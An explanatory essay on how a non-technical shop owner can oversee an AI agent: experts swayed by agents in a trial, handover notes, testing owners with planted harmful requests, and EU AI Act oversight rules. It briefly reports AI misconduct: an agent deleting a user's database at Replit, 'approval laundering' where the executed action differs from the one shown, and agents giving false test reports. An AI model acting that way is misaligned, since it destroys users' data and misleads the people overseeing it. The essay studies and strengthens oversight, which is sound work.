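Experts don't always use advice well either. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool outperformed two thirds of radiologists, yet giving radiologists its predictions did not improve their performance on average. They didn't know when to trust the tool over their own judgement. A baker who asks an AI for a second opinion on her database has the same problem and much less relevant knowledge, so AI help is a poor substitute for someone who can do the review.

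### When the hired expert uses an agent too

An engineer on call will probably use an AI agent as well. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of experts working with one. In the trial, reported in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (working out from data what causes what) to assess an advice program for farms. The practitioners worked with Claude Code for about an hour and had to recommend expanding or ending the program.

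As they worked, participants made four choices between defensible methods, such as how to measure productivity. For each choice, a coin flip that participants didn't know about determined which option the agent would favor. The agent had to argue honestly and change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

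An agent can sway experts who have already formed an opinion. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference changed it in 60% of cases when the agent favored the other option, and in 6% when it agreed with them. When explaining their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent.

The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. When the agent leaned toward expansion, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% otherwise, but the difference was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The trial used a single task, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Following a defensible suggestion is also not a mistake in itself. Three of the 50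 analysts with an agent made serious errors, compared with six of the 11 without one, though those 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average.

An owner has no reason to forbid her engineer to use AI. However, she may pay for a second opinion that only repeats the first, especially if the engineer's tool runs on the same model as her agent. The engineer should write down a diagnosis before reading the agent's, and explain what evidence supports it and how they checked it. A test that failed before the repair and passes afterwards is better evidence than a persuasive explanation.

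The owner should choose an expert in the particular field, such as payments or security, and accept that careful work takes longer. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals did a data-science hiring test with an agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, even if they finished less.

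The agent makes it easier to separate diagnosis from repair. The baker can pay an engineer a fixed fee to find the fault and describe the remedy, then have the agent carry it out, so the engineer gains nothing by recommending a bigger repair. But the engineer can blame the agent if the repair fails, so the fee should include a check of the finished work. For a fault that takes hours to find and a minute to fix, it is simpler to let the engineer do both.

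The platform that hosts the shop may be the best place to start if its own systems could be at fault. Its staff can see backups and logs that an outside engineer can't, and it has a reputation to protect, as Replit's promises after the deletion of Lemkin's database suggest. But a platform paid by flat subscription has an incentive to give quick, cheap answers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer discuss a similar complaint about American health maintenance organisations, which patients accused of giving them inexpensive treatment when they needed expensive treatment. Before the baker relies on the platform's support staff, she should know whether they will restore her data or only explain how to do it, and she should have an engineer's number in case they only explain.

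### The handover note

An engineer who knows nothing about the bakery would normally start by asking the baker what happened, and she would have to explain a system she doesn't understand. The agent should write a note that makes this conversation unnecessary.

Suppose a customer tells the baker that the shop's confirmation page showed her someone else's order. The agent closes the online shop at once and reproduces the fault on a copy, but it can't establish the cause. Its note, with invented details, could read:

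> The owner runs a bakery and isn't technical, so please don't ask her to run commands or change settings. She can answer questions about customers and orders after 1 p.m. On Monday at 10:42, a customer placed order 2318, but the confirmation page showed order 2317, including another customer's name and phone number. Placing two orders within one second on the copy of the shop reproduces the fault. The online shop has been closed since 11:05. I made a backup at 11:10 and restored it on the copy, and all 41 unfilled orders were there. The last change before the fault was the new payment connection, on Thursday. Reversing it on the copy didn't fix the fault. The list of changes, the exact error messages and the server log are attached. Please find the cause, tell us whose details the page may have shown, and describe a safe fix. I can carry it out on the copy for you to check before the shop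 reopens. Your invitation lets you work on the copy and read the live shop's logs, but not change the live shop. It expires on Friday. The owner has approved $200 for the diagnosis, so please ask her before you exceed it. My guess at the cause is in a separate file. Please write down yours before you open it.

The shop's software should fill in the facts in the note, as with requests to the baker. The note contains no passwords, because the baker may forward it to several people. Instead, the engineer gets a temporary account with only the access the job requires.

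The baker has to decide whether to spend $200 and how long the shop can stay closed, and she can decide both without reading the log. If the engineer proposes an expensive rebuild, she can send the same note to another engineer for a second opinion. A good note should also make that opinion cheaper. In the earlier example, if the note cut the price of a diagnosis from $80 to $40, a second opinion would be worth buying once the chance that a small fix was enough exceeded 8%, instead of 16%.

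## Testing whether the owner's answers protect anything

Even if an engineer checks the agent's work, someone also has to check the baker's answers. If she would approve a harmful request as readily as a harmless one, asking her protects nothing. A request can seem clear to the people who wrote it, so the designer has to test real people with requests whose right answers are already known.

### A trial before release

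The testers should resemble the owner, which rules out the designer's colleagues. Yan recruited participants through a testing service in two days, paid each $10 for about 11 minutes, and screened out only software industry workers. At that rate, 40 testers would cost $400 plus the service's fees. For the bakery's agent, shopkeepers would be better than the general public, because many of its requests draw on knowledge of a trade.

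A designer could copy the format Hossain and colleagues used, which had two practice requests followed by 12 real ones and took about 20 minutes in total. The harmful and legitimate requests should look alike, or testers will learn to spot a superficial clue. Writing them in pairs helps. One request might be to delete the orders of customers who cancelled, and the other to delete the orders of customers who haven't collected their cakes yet. A few requests should be impossible for the testers to judge, so the designer can see whether they say so or guess.

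For each request, the designer records the tester's answer, how long it took and how confident the tester was. The designer asks a comprehension question only after the tester has answered, so that the question can't influence the answer. The question should be about a consequence, such as "What happens to the wedding cake if you say yes?" A short questionnaire about workload can wait until the end.

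The Brier score measures how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. It is the average squared gap between their stated confidence and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A perfect score is 0, and saying "50%" every time scores 0.25. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the score was 0.210 with the conventional prompt and 0.143 with the ledger. Speed is a poor substitute for this measure. Hossain and colleagues cite a study in which a new display helped people find errors in agents' records faster but also raised their false confidence.

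The designer also has to decide what counts as harmful. Yan checked actions against the task and also asked participants beforehand how they wanted the agent to handle eight examples. The outcomes matched those wishes in about 75% of cases when people approved each action, and 74% with automated review. A designer can ask testers the same kind of question, although their earlier answers aren't necessarily wiser than their later decisions.

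### Scoring the answers

Discrimination combines the two refusal rates into one number. For the four interfaces in the ledger experiment, it works out as follows.

| | Conventional prompt | Detailed prompt | Log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, of 120 | 54 | 68 | 81 | 91 |
| Legitimate requests refused, of 120 | 10 | 12 | 15 | 17 |
| Discrimination, in percentage points | 36.7 | 46.7 | 55.0 | 61.7 |

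In the earlier bakery example, deleting the old orders carries a 2% risk of losing a $500 cake, and refusing a harmless deletion leaves the baker with a $20 storage bill. With these results, the conventional prompt would save $2.87 per request compared with deleting the orders unasked, and the ledger would save $4.81, before counting the baker's time. The ledger took people about 17 seconds longer, which is worth nine cents at $20 an hour, so in this example the extra $1.94 it saves far exceeds the cost of the added time.

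The two refusal rates should still appear next to the score. An owner who refuses 60% of harmful requests and no legitimate ones scores 60 points. An owner who refuses every harmful request and 40% of legitimate ones also scores 60, but she would block much of her agent's legitimate work.

With only 20 people per interface, the estimated difference in unsafe approvals between the ledger and the log was uncertain by about 12 points either way, so a trial of that size could easily miss a ten-point improvement. Each person made 12 of the 960 decisions, so counting the decisions as independent would have made the result look more precise than it was.

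It is worth running the same requests through the software alone. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of harmful situations and raised false alarms on five of 120 legitimate ones, so its discrimination was 85 points. The comparison with people is loose because the cases were different and the monitor had a complete record. But if software clearly outperforms owners on some kind of request, the software should do the blocking itself. The researchers propose sending people the cases where the monitor is uncertain. For an owner without technical skills, that works only if she knows about the evidence the monitor is missing.

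### Why approval rates and satisfaction mislead

Many products already record how often people approve requests, but the approval rate is a poor measure of protection. Suppose one request in 500 is harmful and the baker answers like the people who used the ledger. She would approve 85.7% of all requests. If she stopped catching any harmful requests but treated the legitimate ones as before, her approval rate would rise to 85.9%, a change nobody would notice.

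The share of correct answers is also a poor measure when harm is rare. The same baker would be right 85.8% of the time, while an owner who approved everything without looking would be right 99.8%. A designer who used this measure to choose between two interfaces would pick the one that made people careless, so harmful and legitimate requests have to be scored separately.

Owners' opinions of a system don't show whether their answers protect anything. Yan asked participants about control, effort, understanding, uncertainty and willingness to use the system. People with standing rules had blocked the least overreach, yet none of their five ratings differed reliably from those of either other group. Participants also gave their ratings before they saw the final list of what the agent had done. A designer could show the list first so that the ratings at least reflect what happened, but they still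 wouldn't measure protection.

### Planted requests in live use

Because no trial can show how the baker will answer in her third month, when requests have become routine and harmful ones are rare, the software occasionally sends her a planted request that is harmful but looks real. It records her answer and then tells her it was a test. Airports similarly project images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags. At the bakery, the software might ask for permission to refund all of last week's orders because one customer complained. It has to intercept her answer so that nothing runs if she says yes.

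Planted tests expose a serious problem quickly. If the baker approved dangerous requests as often as Anthropic's paid testers did, she would have a 98% chance of failing at least one of her first two tests.

Good performance takes much longer to confirm. Suppose she refuses 30 out of 30. If her true miss rate were 10%, she would still have a 4% chance of doing that (0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times), so a rate of almost 10% remains plausible. In general, after *n* refusals without a miss, the highest miss rate that fits the results at 95% confidence is

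1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is roughly 3/*n* once *n* is fairly large.

| Tests refused without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate | Time needed at two tests a month |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 2.5 months |
| 30 | 10% | 15 months |
| 59 | 5% | 2.5 years |
| 299 | 1% | 12.5 years |

The agent's model and the wording of its requests will probably change several times in 15 months, so the early results may no longer apply by the end. A company that serves 300 bakeries can collect 300 results in a month by sending each owner one test, which is enough to compare two versions of a request. But if the company looks only at the average, it could miss a few owners who approve everything, and it will learn little about any one baker.

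More frequent tests would give faster results, but each one interrupts her, and a frightening request may make her trust the agent less. She may also start refusing legitimate requests that look odd. If she meets about one real harmful request a month, as in the earlier example, two tests a month would triple the number she sees. That may keep her alert, but then her results would only hold while the tests continue. Two out of three harmful requests would also be fake, so she might conclude that a strange request is probably a test and that her answer doesn't matter, which would be worse than having no tests.

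The designer should tell the owner at the start that there will be tests, explain each one as soon as she has answered, and let her turn them off. If she fails one, the design needs changing. For example, if she approves a mass refund in a test, a cap on daily refunds will protect her better than a reminder to be careful.

Planted tests also cover only the harms somebody thought of, and they can't measure how many legitimate requests the owner refuses. For that, the designer can go back to a few real refusals a week later and ask the owner whether she would refuse them again.

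### Warning signs in ordinary records

The records the software already keeps can't prove that the owner's answers protect her, but they can show where to look.

- **She answers within seconds.** The time has to be compared with the length of the message. Eight seconds is enough for a parking fee, but nobody can read the message about the database change in that time.
- **Her refusals have nothing to do with risk.** If she refuses 4% of small purchases and 4% of permanent deletions, she may not be telling them apart. Refusals that cluster in her busiest hours point to the timing of the requests.
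- **She often replies "you decide".** If the replies concern one kind of request, that kind probably needs converting into a question about results.
- **She lets requests expire.** One missed deadline means little, but if a third of serious requests expire, the agent is relying on its safe default and the owner is no longer deciding.

All four have innocent explanations, so the designer should ask the owner before changing anything. A good first question is what she expected to happen when she gave a particular answer. This takes a minute and can reveal a misunderstanding that no log would show.

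### What the law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official copy of that part of the law, sets out what the system's design has to make possible. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
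- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the people or organisations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months in most cases, and suspend use if they have reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk.

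Most owners' agents fall outside these rules. The European Commission's *Recital 13* excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity, so someone whose agent books her holidays isn't a deployer. The baker uses hers for business, but taking cake orders is unlikely to count as high-risk. High-risk uses include employment, education and credit assessment, according to the National Law Review. If her agent began ranking applicants for a job at the counter, she could well have duties under Article 26. She has the authority to oversee it and knows what makes a good shop assistant, but she might need training in how such rankings go wrong.

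Neither article applies yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed both for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the date now given in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028.

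The law requires systems that people can oversee "effectively", but these two articles set no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. An overseer who knows about the risk of over-reliance may also still rely too much on the system. Companies may be tempted to settle for paperwork. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says teams often point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight. Results from trials and planted tests would be much better evidence.

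The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document, and has no legal force. In its companion report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) accept that people can't approve every action of an agent that works through many steps. They recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Between those points, people can monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use AI to help them oversee it. A Singapore government guideline they cite lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user.

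They also recommend relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is reasonable if someone measures reliability independently of the owner's approvals. An owner who approves everything would make any agent look reliable, and the agent would then gain more freedom where her review protects her least.

### What a recorded approval proves

Suppose the database change goes wrong and the baker loses her orders. The log shows that somebody using her account approved a message at a certain time, but not that she understood it. It may not even show that the agent did what she approved. Hossain and colleagues cite work on "approval laundering", in which the action that runs differs from the one the user saw.

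In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human in a highly automated system can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology's reputation, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel showed that the system had sent a signal to close a valve, but the valve was still open. Many people still blamed the accident on operator error. An owner who approves a change because the agent reports a successful test is in much the same position if the report is wrong.

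In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms seem safe and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for them. Green wants institutions to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. Before advertising human approval as a safeguard, an agent's maker could meet a similar standard by publishing how many harmful requests owners refuse.

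An approval has uses besides checking the decision. The orders and the money belong to the baker, so only she can consent to putting them at risk, and an agent that risked them without asking would wrong her even if nothing broke. The record of her approval also helps an engineer or insurer work out what happened. Elish and Green could accept all of this, since they object to treating a click as proof that someone competent checked the decision.

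The reply is convincing as long as the approval covers only what she could judge. She can accept an hour's closure and a stated risk to 37 orders, but she can't certify that the migration is correct or consent on behalf of a customer whose allergy note goes missing. Her approval makes her responsible for taking a risk that the agent described accurately, but not for a fault in the code or a false statement in the request. Who has to pay depends on the contract and the country.

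The record should keep these matters apart. It should contain the exact message she saw, the choices she had, how long the message was open, her answer and the action that ran. It should also name whoever vouched for the technical work, or say that nobody did. For the bakery, with invented details, the entry could read:

> On Tuesday at 17:42, the owner accepted an hour's closure on Wednesday and a risk to 37 unfilled orders. She did not assess the database change, and no engineer reviewed it. An automatic test on a copy of the database had passed at 16:20. The change that ran on Wednesday at 09:06 matched the one described to her.

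The shop's software should write this entry and send the baker a copy, because in a dispute the agent's maker would benefit from showing that she agreed to everything.
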